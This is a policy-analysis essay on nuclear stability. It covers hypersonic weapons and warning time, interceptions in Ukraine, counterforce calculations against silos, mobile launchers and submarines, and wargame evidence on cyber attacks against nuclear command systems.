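Speed is only half of the claim about warning time. The other half is that hypersonic weapons are hard to detect, which is true of ground radar. A radar cannot detect an object below the horizon, and for an object at height h the distance to it along the ground, at the moment it comes into view, is

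s = R arccos(R / (R + h))

where R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km. The times below assume that the object is heading for the radar at 5 km/s.

| Height of the object | Distance at which it comes into view | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 40 km (glider) | about 710 km | 2.4 minutes |
| 200 km (a low ballistic path) | about 1,580 km | 5.3 minutes |
| 1,200 km (a high ballistic path) | about 3,600 km | 12 minutes |

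This is a simplification, because speed and height change during a flight, a radar can detect a target only when it is somewhat above the horizon, and the weapon may be aimed at a city far behind the radar or to one side of it. But the differences are large enough to remain after correcting for these factors, and they show that a ballistic missile on a low path is also hidden from radar for much of its flight.

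Satellites still detect the launch and may also be able to track the glide. Tracy and Wright calculated how brightly the glider's hot skin would radiate and compared this with public estimates of what American satellites can detect. For the older Defense Support Program satellites, they used a threshold of 20 kilowatts per steradian (a measure of brightness in one direction), which other analysts had inferred from the detection of Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. A glider that starts its glide at 6 km/s would stay above that threshold for 19 minutes, covering about three-quarters of its maximum range. For the newer SBIRS satellites, the estimated threshold is 6 kilowatts per steradian, and the glider would stay above it for nearly the whole glide. After fading from view, the glider could move at most about 200 km sideways and 400 km forwards, so its position would be uncertain within an area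 about the size of Pennsylvania.

A senior Pentagon official said in 2020 that gliders were at least 20 times dimmer than the targets these satellites could track. Tracy and Wright reply that the official compared the glider with a rocket plume, but should have compared it with the faintest source the sensor can detect. Their argument seems right for detection, but continuous tracking is less certain because the figure for the newer satellites comes from a 2004 study of a hypothetical system.

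A glider therefore takes away little of the total warning time for a country with working satellites, but it does take away the radar confirmation that American procedure normally requires. If the radar near the target detects a glider only two or three minutes before impact, a president who wants to launch on warning would have to decide on infrared evidence alone, unless the glider happened to pass over a radar further forward.

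Glide weapons therefore make defenders depend more on satellites that an opponent can attack. In the Baltic scenario, Russia has disabled some of these satellites. If all of Russia's long-range weapons were ballistic and flew high, clear radar screens would still be fairly good evidence that no nuclear attack was on its way. If Russia also has intercontinental gliders, clear screens would give American officers much weaker evidence. Neither the anti-satellite weapon nor the glider would cause this problem by itself, although a state with few or no warning satellites would already face it in peacetime.

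### Interceptions in Ukraine

General Mark Milley, when chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that there was no defence against hypersonic weapons. Russia's war in Ukraine first tested this claim with the Kinzhal, which Russia adapted from a ground-launched missile for firing from aircraft. Vladimir Putin introduced it in 2018 as a hypersonic weapon. Tracy (2026), in *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use*, notes that some analysts prefer to call it "aeroballistic" because it may not generate enough lift to manoeuvre like a true glider.

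Russia first fired Kinzhal missiles in March 2022, at two supply depots. On 4 May 2023 Ukraine shot one down over Kyiv with an American-made Patriot system, and twelve days later it shot down a volley of six. In the early interceptions Ukraine used a version of the Patriot interceptor that dates from the late 1990s. Since then, according to Tracy, it has reportedly succeeded in about a quarter of its attempts.

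The Tsirkon (or Zircon) is a better test because nobody disputes that it is a hypersonic cruise missile. Most accounts put its first use in February 2024, and by the end of that year Ukraine had reportedly intercepted slightly more than a third of those fired. A Ukrainian air force spokesperson explained that the missiles slow down as they dive through the dense lower air, which brings them within reach of Patriot and a French-Italian system. In a later paper, Wright and Tracy find that gliders also have to keep up their speed throughout the glide to evade defences.

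These results disprove the claim that nobody can stop such missiles, but most of the missiles got through. The figures are rough because they rely heavily on Ukrainian reports, and because the Kinzhal rate is a share of interception attempts while the Tsirkon rate is a share of missiles used. The rates also depend heavily on where Russia aims, since a Patriot battery protects only a small area. Neither missile is an intercontinental glider.

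Tracy uses these cases to support a theory of "normalization through use", in which officials and analysts describe a weapon as revolutionary or dismiss it as obsolete before its first use, then treat it as one more missile after seeing it in combat. Joe Biden called the Kinzhal "consequential" but said that it carried the same warhead as any other missile, and Milley later said that Russia's hypersonic weapons had produced no game-changing effects. Tracy's evidence is largely statements by officials and analysts in NATO countries. Officials had reason to exaggerate Russian weapons earlier, when budgets were being set, and to play them down during the war, so their language may have changed more than their beliefs did.

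Russia's own use of the missiles, as a small part of mixed attacks, supports Tracy's view more directly. According to Ukrainian air force figures in razomua.media's *690 attack weapons, 4 killed, "Oreshnik" on Bila Tserkva*, Russia fired two Kinzhals and three Tsirkons among 90 missiles and 600 drones on 24 May 2026. *Russian attacks kill 12, injure 82 across Ukraine over past day* (Rannou, 2026) reports that Russia was still firing Tsirkons alongside cruise missiles and drones in late November.

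### The Oreshnik and China's orbital test

On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at a factory in Dnipro. Ukrainian officials at first took it for an intercontinental missile. The Oreshnik can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, and some analysts quoted in The Kyiv Independent's *Russia launched Oreshnik missile at Ukraine, Zelensky says* consider it an upgrade of the RS-26, which Russia first developed in 2011. It does not glide, although Putin and much of the press called it hypersonic.

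The Kremlin said that Russia had sent Washington an automatic notice about half an hour before that launch, through the two countries' nuclear risk reduction centres, and the Pentagon confirmed receiving brief notice. American satellites were about to detect a large rocket capable of carrying nuclear warheads, and no sensor could have shown the officers on duty whether its warheads were nuclear or conventional. The notice gave them some reason to expect a conventional strike on Ukraine. This precedent is encouraging, but Washington was not the target. In a war between Russia and NATO, each side would have good reason to keep its launches secret and to distrust any notice it received.

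Russia fired the Oreshnik again at the Lviv region in January 2026 and at Bila Tserkva, south of Kyiv, on 24 May. The May strike, the third, set fire to three garages, according to razomua.media's *"Oreshnik" for $20 million — in garages*. In *Russia carries out massive attack on Kyiv region, including Oreshnik missile strike* (2026), military experts told Novaya Gazeta Europe that the weapon was "still raw". Tracy, writing after only the first strike, concluded that observers had quickly come to see the Oreshnik as a normal weapon. The response to the third strike fits that conclusion less well. DW quoted President Macron calling the missile's use "a form of escalation", and Chancellor Merz used similar words. Their condemnation doesn't show that they feared nuclear war, but European leaders evidently still put the Oreshnik in a different class from the cruise missiles that Russia fires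 almost every week.

China's test in the summer of 2021 shows another kind of ambiguity. A Chinese rocket carried a glider most of the way round the world before releasing it towards a target in China, according to General John Hyten, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Beijing said it had tested a reusable spacecraft. The Pentagon later put the distance at about 40,000 km and the flight time at more than 100 minutes, over three times as long as an intercontinental missile needs. Such a weapon would be useful because it could reach the United States from the south, while the main American warning radars mostly watch the northern approaches. Satellites would detect the launch, but the launch alone wouldn't reveal whether the rocket was carrying a weapon or a spacecraft. A single test doesn't show that China intends to deploy the system.

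### What the weapons cost and who has them

American hypersonic weapons are conventional, so they have to land much closer to their targets than Russia's nuclear-armed Avangard, which counted under New START while that treaty lasted. The Congressional Research Service's *Hypersonic Weapons* (2023) notes that this need for accuracy makes them harder to build than nuclear-armed Chinese and Russian systems.

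The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Hypersonic Weapons and Alternatives* (2023) compared hypersonic missiles with ballistic missiles of the same range fitted with manoeuvrable warheads. Buying 300 of the ballistic missiles and keeping them in service for 20 years would cost $13.4 billion, or about $45 million each. The same number of hypersonic missiles would cost $17.9 billion, or about $60 million each, partly because their electronics must survive long flights at temperatures of up to 3,000°F (about 1,650°C). Smaller hypersonic missiles fired from aircraft would be cheaper, at $14.9 million each before the cost of sustaining them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

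The budget office found that hypersonic missiles, despite their extra cost, would probably be no more likely to reach their targets unless the opponent had highly effective long-range defences, which no potential opponent of the United States had deployed. Such defences intercept warheads in space, and gliders fly below their reach. Russia and China face American defences of this kind, though limited ones, so gliders make more sense for them. Tracy and Wright think this is probably why both countries want gliders.

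The United States nevertheless finished fielding its first battery in late 2026. The army had planned to deploy the weapon, called Dark Eagle, in 2023, but testing problems delayed it. On 30 November Forces News' *Much-delayed Dark Eagle hypersonic long-range missile ready to go, says US General* quoted the general in charge of the programme as saying the battery was "fully fielded", with a second and a third to follow. A battery has four launchers, and its missiles have a range of more than 2,700 km. A full load is eight missiles, according to Judson (2025), in *US Army's first hypersonic battery to be fully equipped by December*.

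According to the Pentagon, China first deployed the DF-17 in 2020. Russia has the Avangard, Kinzhal and Tsirkon in service. Belarusian President Alexander Lukashenko has said that Oreshnik missiles have been on combat alert in his country since December 2025.

### Less time or more ambiguity?

Much of the pressure to shoot first that is blamed on hypersonic weapons has existed since the arrival of the intercontinental ballistic missile, which is about as fast and which no country can reliably stop in large numbers. The Hudson Institute's *Hypersonic weapons could tilt war in favor of Russia, China* argues that each side knows its missile defences won't work and so tries to destroy the other's missiles before they fly, and that short warning tempts governments to launch as soon as a sensor indicates an attack. But gliders don't make submarines at sea any easier to find, so they do little to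 reduce the retaliation an attacker would have to expect.

Speed matters more in regional wars. An ordinary cruise missile flying at 250 metres per second would need three hours to cover Dark Eagle's range, while the budget office expects hypersonic missiles to strike targets thousands of kilometres away in 15 to 30 minutes. A command post or a mobile launcher could move in three hours but perhaps not in 15 minutes. However, manoeuvrable ballistic missiles could strike about as quickly, so the concern should be fast, accurate conventional missiles in general.

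The case that hypersonic weapons add ambiguity is stronger. As with the DF-26, it is hard to tell whether a DF-17 or an Oreshnik carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and Russian and Chinese officers would have to take Washington's word that American gliders are conventional. A glider's target also stays uncertain for longer than a ballistic missile's. A Russian officer who detected a Dark Eagle over the Baltic might not know until the last few minutes whether it was heading for an air-defence battery or for a command post that also serves nuclear forces. Eight missiles can't disarm Russia, but they might be enough to destroy a few radars or command posts. As Kroenig and Massa's objection implies, a government with a secure second strike could still wait and see what the missile hit. This ambiguity therefore seems more likely to lead to nuclear alerts and dispersals than directly to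 a launch.

Gliders have also contributed to an arms race. Russia and China probably built them to get past American defences, and the United States has responded with its own missiles, new tracking satellites and, more recently, plans for the Golden Dome missile shield. The Pentagon asked Congress for $4.7 billion for hypersonic research in the 2023 financial year, up from $3.8 billion the year before. In March 2026 an Atlantic Council task force called for still more in *The imperative for hypersonic strike weapons and counterhypersonic defenses*.

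Governments can waste a lot of money by guessing wrong about each other's technology. In an interview for Texas National Security Review's *Beyond the Hype* (2026), Tracy recalls that American engineers in the 1960s designed decoys to defeat a Soviet missile defence they assumed would resemble their own. In 1964 the Soviet Union paraded a completely different system, against which the decoys would have been useless. *Technology Acquisition and Arms Control* (2022) warns of a similar mistake in the current debate, in which analysts propose solutions to the wrong problems and might make matters worse.

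A glider's effect on stability depends a good deal on its mission. If Moscow believes that Avangard would get its retaliation through American defences, Russia has less reason to fire early in a crisis. A conventional glider aimed at Russian radars and command posts gives Russia more reason to fire early, even though the two weapons fly in much the same way.

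## Calculations of whether nuclear forces could be found and disabled

An American attack on Russia's nuclear forces would rely on more than gliders. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argues that new technology is making nuclear weapons harder to hide and protect. States have protected these weapons by keeping them in hardened concrete silos, hiding them at sea or on mobile launchers, and building more than an enemy could hit. Accurate missiles now threaten the silos, better sensors make hidden weapons easier to find, and arms cuts since the Cold War have left fewer weapons for an attacker to hit. These changes lower R, the retaliatory damage in Schelling's comparison, and make a first strike more tempting.

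### Silos

An attacker knows where the silos are, so this part of the calculation is the most solid. A silo fails only if a warhead explodes close to it. Let L be the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo, and C the median distance by which warheads miss. The chance that one warhead succeeds is roughly

1 − 0.5^((L/C)²)

Press's 2023 conference chapter, *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, gives a median miss distance of 183 metres for the Minuteman III missile in 1985 and about 120 metres for the current version. If the lethal radius, L, is 200 metres, a round number chosen for illustration, the chance that one warhead destroys a silo rises from 56 to 85 per cent, and the chance that at least one of two does so rises from 81 to 98 per cent. Press's own figures for two warheads are 79 and 96 per cent, assuming a yield of 335 kilotons and silos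 that withstand 3,000 pounds per square inch. Submarine missiles have improved even more. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a short version of the 2017 article, puts the chance that one submarine-launched warhead destroys a silo at about 9 per cent in 1985 and 90 per cent in 2017.

L grows only with the cube root of the yield, so an attacker who halves the miss distance can use a warhead with one-eighth of the yield. Accurate warheads can also explode high enough above the ground to cause little fallout. Press expects that attackers will soon be able to carry out such strikes mostly with conventional weapons. Both changes might make a leader less reluctant to order the attack.

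A 96 per cent success rate would still leave eight of 200 silos intact on average, and the chance of destroying all 200 would be only 0.03 per cent. Cold War planners could not simply add warheads, because one explosion might destroy or deflect the next warhead to arrive, a problem known as fratricide. Lieber and Press argue that accuracy has largely removed this limit. Press's 96 per cent success rate with two warheads per silo implies 80 per cent for each warhead, so a third warhead would raise the rate to 99.2 per cent and the chance of destroying every silo to about 20 per cent. With four warheads per silo, that chance would be 73 per cent, but the attack would use 800 warheads, more than half the number New START allowed each side. All these figures cover only silos, and many of the silos will be empty when the warheads arrive if the victim launches on warning.

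### Launchers on the road

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which even accurate weapons can't destroy unless someone finds them first. Press points to drones, ground sensors and radar satellites that watch for longer and pick up more kinds of signal, and to software that can find a launcher in data that human analysts have no time to examine. The Pentagon has paid for such software, and DSIAC's *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program* describes research on using AI to track mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere.

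Lieber and Press mapped North Korea's road network to estimate how much of it sensors could cover. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, found the analysis impressive but noted that they concede in a footnote that the result does not apply to much larger countries such as Russia and China. MIT researchers Carr and MacDonald objected more broadly that improving technology doesn't show that a new era has begun.

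The number of warheads needed to destroy a mobile launcher depends heavily on the time since it was last seen. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) reports that the 21 SkySat imaging satellites pass over a given target about six times a day, and that their operator plans up to 30 passes. With six passes, the gap between sightings is four hours, and a launcher driving at 40 kilometres per hour could by then be anywhere within 160 km, an area of about 80,000 square kilometres. With 30 passes, the gap is 48 minutes and the area is about 3,200 square kilometres. If one warhead can destroy launchers over 30 square kilometres, the attacker needs roughly 2,700 warheads to destroy a single launcher after four hours and 107 after 48 minutes. Launchers mostly keep to roads, which shrinks the area, but the satellites' cameras can't see through cloud.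 To be useful, tracking has to be nearly continuous, and the data have to be accurate and reach the attacker in time, as *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) also stresses.

In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 doctoral thesis, MacDonald simulated networks of radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud, to calculate what continuous tracking would take. The thesis also modelled attacks on a peer and a weaker opponent. The networks needed 50 or more satellites, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars. MacDonald thought the networks were unlikely to upset strategic stability because cheap or already available countermeasures would defeat them.

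Of the two parts of this result, the price is more likely to change. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that reaching low orbit cost about $65,000 per kilogram on the Space Shuttle and $1,500 on a Falcon Heavy. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects AI to cut the cost of developing and building military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, because much of the cost of aerospace products pays for the work of engineers, lawyers and managers. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford satellites, underwater drones and interceptors that its rival could not match.

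The cost of hiding launchers matters as well as the cost of finding them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours published in March 2026, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment list countermeasures that need no advanced technology, such as netting over roads and trucks that look and behave like launchers. Pimpale compares the cost of silos and missiles with the cost of the weapons that would defeat them, and a dummy truck costs much less than either. AI could also help the hider design better deceptions. An article in War on the Rocks described the old assumption that information technology favours finders as closer to wishful thinking than to analysis. The price of a satellite therefore seems less important than whether software can learn to tell a launcher from a good decoy, which no public calculation settles.

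### Submarines

Submarines are harder to find because seawater blocks radar and nearly every other signal except low-frequency sound. Winter-Levy writes that AI might help by combining faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors and radar images of wakes, and that underwater drones could then follow the submarine. Pimpale adds that satellites with lasers of certain frequencies might detect even a stationary submarine at depths of up to 200 metres in clear weather. That depth looks optimistic because seawater absorbs so much light.

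False alarms are a large part of the difficulty of finding submarines. Suppose ten submarines are somewhere in ten million square kilometres of ocean, and a sensor scans every square kilometre. It recognises a submarine 90 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm in one in every 100,000 empty squares. One scan would produce about 100 false contacts and nine real ones, and it would miss one submarine. Better software could remove most of the false contacts, and repeated scans would help. But Winter-Levy notes that one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so finding nine out of ten would be far from enough. A defender can also create false contacts by playing recordings of a submarine underwater.

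Winter-Levy cites work by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. This seems the better judgement for the near term, but 20 years is a long time to forecast a contest that depends partly on AI. Cold War history also gives reason for caution. Press writes that the United States was at times trailing every Soviet missile submarine at sea, and that the Soviet Union often didn't know who was ahead. Progress in software is even harder to detect. A rival can see new satellites, but it may not notice that an opponent has learned to extract more from data it already collects.

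### China's uncertain retaliation

China lived with a vulnerable nuclear force for decades. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) used a simplified exchange model to estimate how much of China's force would survive a first strike and still be able to retaliate. Chinese retaliation was "far from assured" in all three cases modelled, a Soviet attack in 1984 and American attacks in 2000 and 2010. Beijing evidently thought that much less than assured retaliation was enough. Wu's earlier article, *Certainty of Uncertainty*, calls this principle "first strike uncertainty", meaning that the attacker must never feel confident of destroying the whole force.

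This is evidence against the idea that a state is in danger as soon as its retaliation becomes doubtful. Ludvik makes a similar point about other small nuclear powers, whose stronger enemies considered disarming attacks but never carried one out. But these cases can't show how much doubt is enough. Press notes that almost every other nuclear state has rejected the Chinese view for its own forces, and that China abandoned it as it grew more powerful.

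### A hundred launchers and one command system

Suppose a country has 100 launchers and an attacker destroys each one independently with probability 0.95. On average, five survive. The chance that none survives is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent.

Now add a 10 per cent chance that a single failure of the command system stops all retaliation, however many launchers are left. The chance of no retaliation becomes

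0.10 + 0.90 × 0.006 ≈ 0.105

or about 10.5 per cent. The average number of launchers able to fire falls only from 5 to 4.5, so an analyst who reported averages would hardly notice the change.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors | No retaliation, launchers alone | No retaliation, with the shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 10.5% |
| 96% | 4 | 1.7% | 11.5% |
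| 98% | 2 | 13.3% | 21.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 36.6% | 42.9% |

Raising the attacker's success rate against each launcher from 95 to 96 per cent adds about one percentage point to the chance of disabling the whole force, while the shared failure adds ten. To gain as much by hunting launchers, the attacker would have to cut each one's chance of survival from 5 to about 2.3 per cent. The comparison reverses at higher success rates, where going from 98 to 99 per cent adds more than 20 points. But the publicly known obstacles to tracking suggest that nobody is near such rates against a large force on alert.

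The 10 per cent figure is invented, and nobody outside government can estimate the real one, especially for a cyber attack. States also prepare for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister, and the Soviet Union built a system, Perimeter, to order retaliation if its leaders had been killed. But the technologies that threaten launchers also threaten command systems. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* describes command systems as especially exposed to more accurate weapons and better sensors.

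Winter-Levy suggests that a cyber operation might give the attacker time, so even a temporary failure could matter. If the operation delays the launch order for a few hours, the attacker could search and strike again. If the second strike also destroys 95 per cent of the remaining launchers, each launcher has a 0.25 per cent chance of surviving both rounds, and the chance that none survives rises from 0.6 to 78 per cent. The second round would probably be less effective than the first, because the surviving launchers would be scattered and the attacker would be short of weapons. Specialists working alone could still miss the danger, because a cyber specialist might dismiss a delay of a few hours as harmless and a missile specialist might model only one round.

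The assumption that each launcher is found or missed independently matters just as much. If the attacker's tracking network has a 95 per cent chance of finding all 100 launchers and a 5 per cent chance of finding none, five still survive on average, but the chance that none survives is 95 per cent. Real forces lie somewhere between this case and full independence. One discovery may expose every launcher of the same model that uses its radio in the same way, and one good decoy may protect them all.

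Press suggests that missile defences might stop the few surviving weapons. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, says the United States has 44 interceptors for this purpose, each with a 55 per cent chance of success. Firing eight at each of five warheads without decoys would give about a 99 per cent chance of stopping all five if failures were independent. If each warhead came with nine decoys that the defence could not tell apart from it, the chance would fall below 3 per cent. *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) finds that small interceptors in orbit would not solve this problem, because they could reach their targets only in mid-flight, when decoys work. Cheaper interceptors would help much more if they could hit a missile while its engine was still burning.

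### Countermeasures and their side effects

A state that doubts its second strike has many ways to protect it, and some of them make a crisis more dangerous.

| Measure | How it protects retaliation | What it may make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys and netting | The attacker has more to watch and hit | Governments find it harder to count each other's forces |
| Faster or more frequent movement | Old sightings become useless | Accidents, and alarm if movement looks like preparation to fire |
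| Jamming or destroying satellites | Launchers can move unseen | The victim may lose sensors or links it needs for nuclear warning and command |
| Radio silence or delegated launch authority | Orders are harder to intercept or cut off | Leaders have less control over their weapons |
| A larger arsenal | More weapons survive | Rivals build more in response |
| Launch on warning | Missiles leave before the attack lands | A false alarm could start a nuclear war |

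Decoys are probably the safest of these countermeasures, since they add to the attacker's doubts without threatening anyone. Jamming and anti-satellite attacks are among the most dangerous in a crisis because they could lead to misinterpreted warnings, as in the Baltic scenario.

Doubling the force in the example to 200 launchers cuts the chance that none survives from 0.6 to 0.004 per cent, but it lowers the total risk of no retaliation only from 10.5 to 10 per cent, because the shared failure is still possible. Building more weapons could nevertheless set off an arms race. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) argues that states will respond to better tracking by building up their nuclear forces beyond what prudence requires. Launch on warning avoids the vulnerability of the launchers, but it relies more on the sensors and command system, where one fault can do the most harm.

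*Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026) argues that orbital weapons of the kind China appeared to test in 2021 should improve stability if they make retaliation more certain to get through missile defences. But the same weapons could also strike leaders and command centres with a few warheads early in a crisis, with very little warning.

Other measures do less harm. Fetter and Sankaran suggest replacing the few large warning and communications satellites with big constellations of small ones, which an attacker could not quickly disable. Press recommends a mix of mobile and hardened forces. An attacker would then have to solve several problems at once, and finding the mobile weapons might take so long that the remaining forces would have warning. A government with such a force would also have less reason to fear ambiguous signs. Press values forces that can disperse visibly in a crisis,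 because dispersal shows concern and makes the forces safer, but admits that alerts can escalate. Acton, Li and Zhao expect opponents to misread such dispersal.

### What a planner could achieve and what an opponent might fear

To disarm Russia or China, an American planner would need to know where nearly every weapon is, strike them almost simultaneously and trust a plan that nobody could rehearse against the real target. Lalwani doubts that a president would believe an AI system's output showing the location of all of China's weapons, or would attack even if they did. On the public evidence, a reliable disarming strike against either country does not look possible for now. North Korea is more vulnerable because it has a smaller force and fewer roads for its mobile launchers.

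Some planners would accept an attack that did not destroy all of an enemy's nuclear forces. Supporters of damage limitation see a great difference between losing two cities and losing twenty, while critics think the prospect of either loss would rule out an attack. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes American strategy as resting partly on the premise that "victory is possible" in a nuclear war. Leaders who accept this premise would consider destroying 95 of 100 launchers a large gain.

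An opponent has to judge American abilities from outside and has good reason to assume the worst. According to an expert workshop report quoted by Government Executive (2018), a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". Russia and China appear to believe they are still vulnerable to American nuclear pre-emption, despite more than a decade of modernising and expanding their forces, according to a summary of a workshop on military competition published by the Center for Global Security Research (2026).

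Both sides could agree on the odds and still draw opposite conclusions. If a tracking network has a 95 per cent chance of finding every launcher and a 5 per cent chance of finding none, a cautious planner considering a strike sees a one-in-twenty risk of full retaliation and holds back. The opponent sees a 95 per cent chance of being disarmed and has a strong reason to disperse its launchers at the first sign of a crisis. In peacetime, according to Pimpale, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison, where they are easiest to hit, so the pressure to move them would come early in a crisis.

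## Wargames and survey experiments on cyber attacks against nuclear command

In the example of the hundred launchers, a 10 per cent chance of a command failure mattered more than a slight improvement in finding the trucks. That calculation left out what each government knows. If a cyber operation causes the failure, the attacker knows about it and the victim may not. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) bases a theory of nuclear crises on this difference. Researchers have since used wargames and survey experiments to see how people behave when they have such a weapon or think one is aimed at them.

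### An advantage that has to stay secret

Nuclear weapons deter because an opponent can learn a lot about them and still be unable to stop them. The Soviet Union paraded its missiles through Red Square and let American satellites photograph its bases. Cyber weapons depend on flaws the victim hasn't noticed, so a government that reveals enough to make a threat believable also reveals enough for the victim to fix those flaws. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and engineers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem and conclude that cyber weapons are much better for winning a war than for deterring one.

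Some invented figures show how this could cause a war. Suppose that government A will press its claim to an island only if it puts the chance of nuclear retaliation below 2 per cent. Both A and its rival, B, put the chance at 50 per cent, so A backs down. Then A's hackers get into B's command system, and A's estimate drops to 1 per cent, so it presses its claim. B still puts the chance at 50 per cent, so it stands firm, expecting A to back down. A could clear up the misunderstanding by telling B about the intrusion, but B would then fix the vulnerability and A would lose its advantage.

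Most writers had worried about cyber attacks that the victim detects, because those create pressure to use nuclear weapons before losing them. Gartzke and Lindsay think undetected attacks are more dangerous. They expect the following outcomes in a crisis where each side tries to make the other back down.

| What the victim knows | Command system intact | Command system compromised |
|---|---|---|
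| Detects nothing | Deterrence works | War, because the victim overestimates its strength |
| Detects an intrusion and can't repair it | The attacker can bluff, or the victim may fire early | The victim gives way, or may fire early |
| Detects an intrusion and repairs it (or thinks so) | Mutual hostility grows | Mutual hostility grows |

The left-hand column includes false alarms, in which the victim wrongly believes an intrusion has happened. Gartzke and Lindsay expect the greatest danger when a strong cyber power, such as the United States, faces a weak one, such as North Korea, because the attack is likely to succeed and the victim is unlikely to notice.

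The theory probably exaggerates how open nuclear states are. They hide their submarines and mobile launchers, and China relied for decades on keeping attackers in doubt. But the argument can still hold, since it depends mainly on both sides agreeing that some weapons would get through. The claim that revealing a cyber weapon makes it useless is also too strong in some cases, as Gartzke and Lindsay acknowledge. An attacker could keep some leverage after revealing a weapon if it had several ways into the system or an implant buried in the hardware.

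There is little direct evidence that governments plan cyber attacks on nuclear command. The best evidence Gartzke and Lindsay offer is Canopy Wing, an alleged American Cold War programme that an East German intelligence officer learned of from stolen documents. It reportedly included blocking Soviet communications just before an attack and using computer-simulated voices to give false orders to aircraft and submarines.

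### The International Crisis Wargame

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, tested how people respond to these incentives. Over about two years, 580 people in 115 teams played their wargame at institutions including the US Naval War College, Sandia National Laboratories and Stanford, and in countries including Norway, Argentina and Thailand. About 71 per cent were American, and 56 per cent had at least fifteen years of professional experience. Only 16 per cent described themselves as nuclear experts and 15 per cent as cyber experts.

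Each team of four to six players acted as the cabinet of "Our State", which had the same nuclear and conventional forces as its neighbour, "Other State". In the first scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising in a border region, declares the region its own and threatens to defend it with nuclear weapons. In the second, Other State invades Our State, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. The teams wrote a plan for each scenario, choosing from sixteen types of action, and each player then explained their choices in a survey.

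The organisers randomly gave each team one of four combinations of cyber cards. Some teams had an exploit, a way into Other State's nuclear command system that had a high chance of cutting off its ability to launch. Some learned from their intelligence service that Other State had such an exploit against them. Others had both an exploit and this vulnerability, or neither. According to the cards, nobody knew how long the access or its effects would last.

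The game's cyber weapon was deliberately extreme. Earlier research had found that cyber operations rarely change how people behave in a crisis, so Schneider and colleagues wanted to test a case in which they were most likely to do so. They note that a real weapon this effective is unlikely unless the target has a highly centralised command system with few backups. The game therefore provides some evidence of how people react when they believe such a weapon exists, but its percentages are not forecasts.

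### Players feared the flaw less than they trusted the weapon

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9 per cent did.

| Team's cyber cards | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

In the second scenario, the teams that doubted their own command system were the least likely to ready their weapons, while almost 90 per cent of the teams with an exploit went on alert. The theory of crisis instability predicts that the doubting teams would be the quickest to do so. Among players whose team had a vulnerability and no exploit, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second thought the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some explained that they doubted that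 their weapons would work. In Gartzke and Lindsay's scheme, these teams had detected an intrusion they could not repair, and they mostly behaved like victims who give way. This supports Kroenig and Massa's objection that threatened states have better options than firing first.

The exploit made teams bolder. In the second scenario, 82 per cent of the teams that had only an exploit used it, as did 92 per cent of those that also had a vulnerability. Many players called it a less escalatory option, since it was covert and destroyed nothing visible. But they often combined it with attacks that were overt and visibly destructive. Of the 43 teams that described a counterforce campaign in their plans, 20 relied on the cyber attack, 19 combined it with attacks by other means, such as air strikes or special forces, and four planned a campaign without it. Governments have also combined cyber operations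 with bombing. As Trinkunas and Lin note, the United States has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear facilities, though Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Being vulnerable to the same kind of attack made players more cautious only when the stakes were low. In the first scenario, teams with both the exploit and vulnerability cards used their exploit about half as often as teams with only the exploit card. In the second scenario, this restraint disappeared, and some teams said they attacked because their own system might already be compromised.

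Schneider and colleagues were also worried by how teams dealt with their vulnerability. Many chose the "always" side of the always/never dilemma by giving launch authority to lower-level commanders or seeking to automate retaliation, and some planned to announce this as a deterrent. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. Under that order, a computer fault that looked like a hack could have started a nuclear war without any minister deciding to start one. The published results don't include the number of teams that delegated authority, so it is hard to say how common the impulse was.

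### How much weight the numbers can bear

The link between the exploit and nuclear use is unlikely to be due to chance. If roughly 100 teams played the second scenario, about nine used nuclear weapons, and all nine had an exploit. About half of all teams had one, so if the exploit made no difference, the probability of this pattern would be around 0.5⁹, or 0.2 per cent. The gap between 21 and 11 per cent is much weaker evidence because it is a difference of only about three teams. The difference in alerts between teams with and without an exploit in the first scenario is also modest. If teams were spread evenly across the groups, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in five.

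Schneider and colleagues' conclusion that the players were overconfident is less clear. Players read on their card that the exploit would probably work, so a team that believed it had some reason to be bold. The vulnerability card used similar wording, but it gave Other State's view of its own weapon, which a sensible player might discount. Teams that had no exploit provide better evidence of overconfidence. In the second scenario, a little over 30 per cent of them planned a cyber attack on Other State's nuclear command even though nobody had told them that such an attack was possible, and many made it the centrepiece of their plans.

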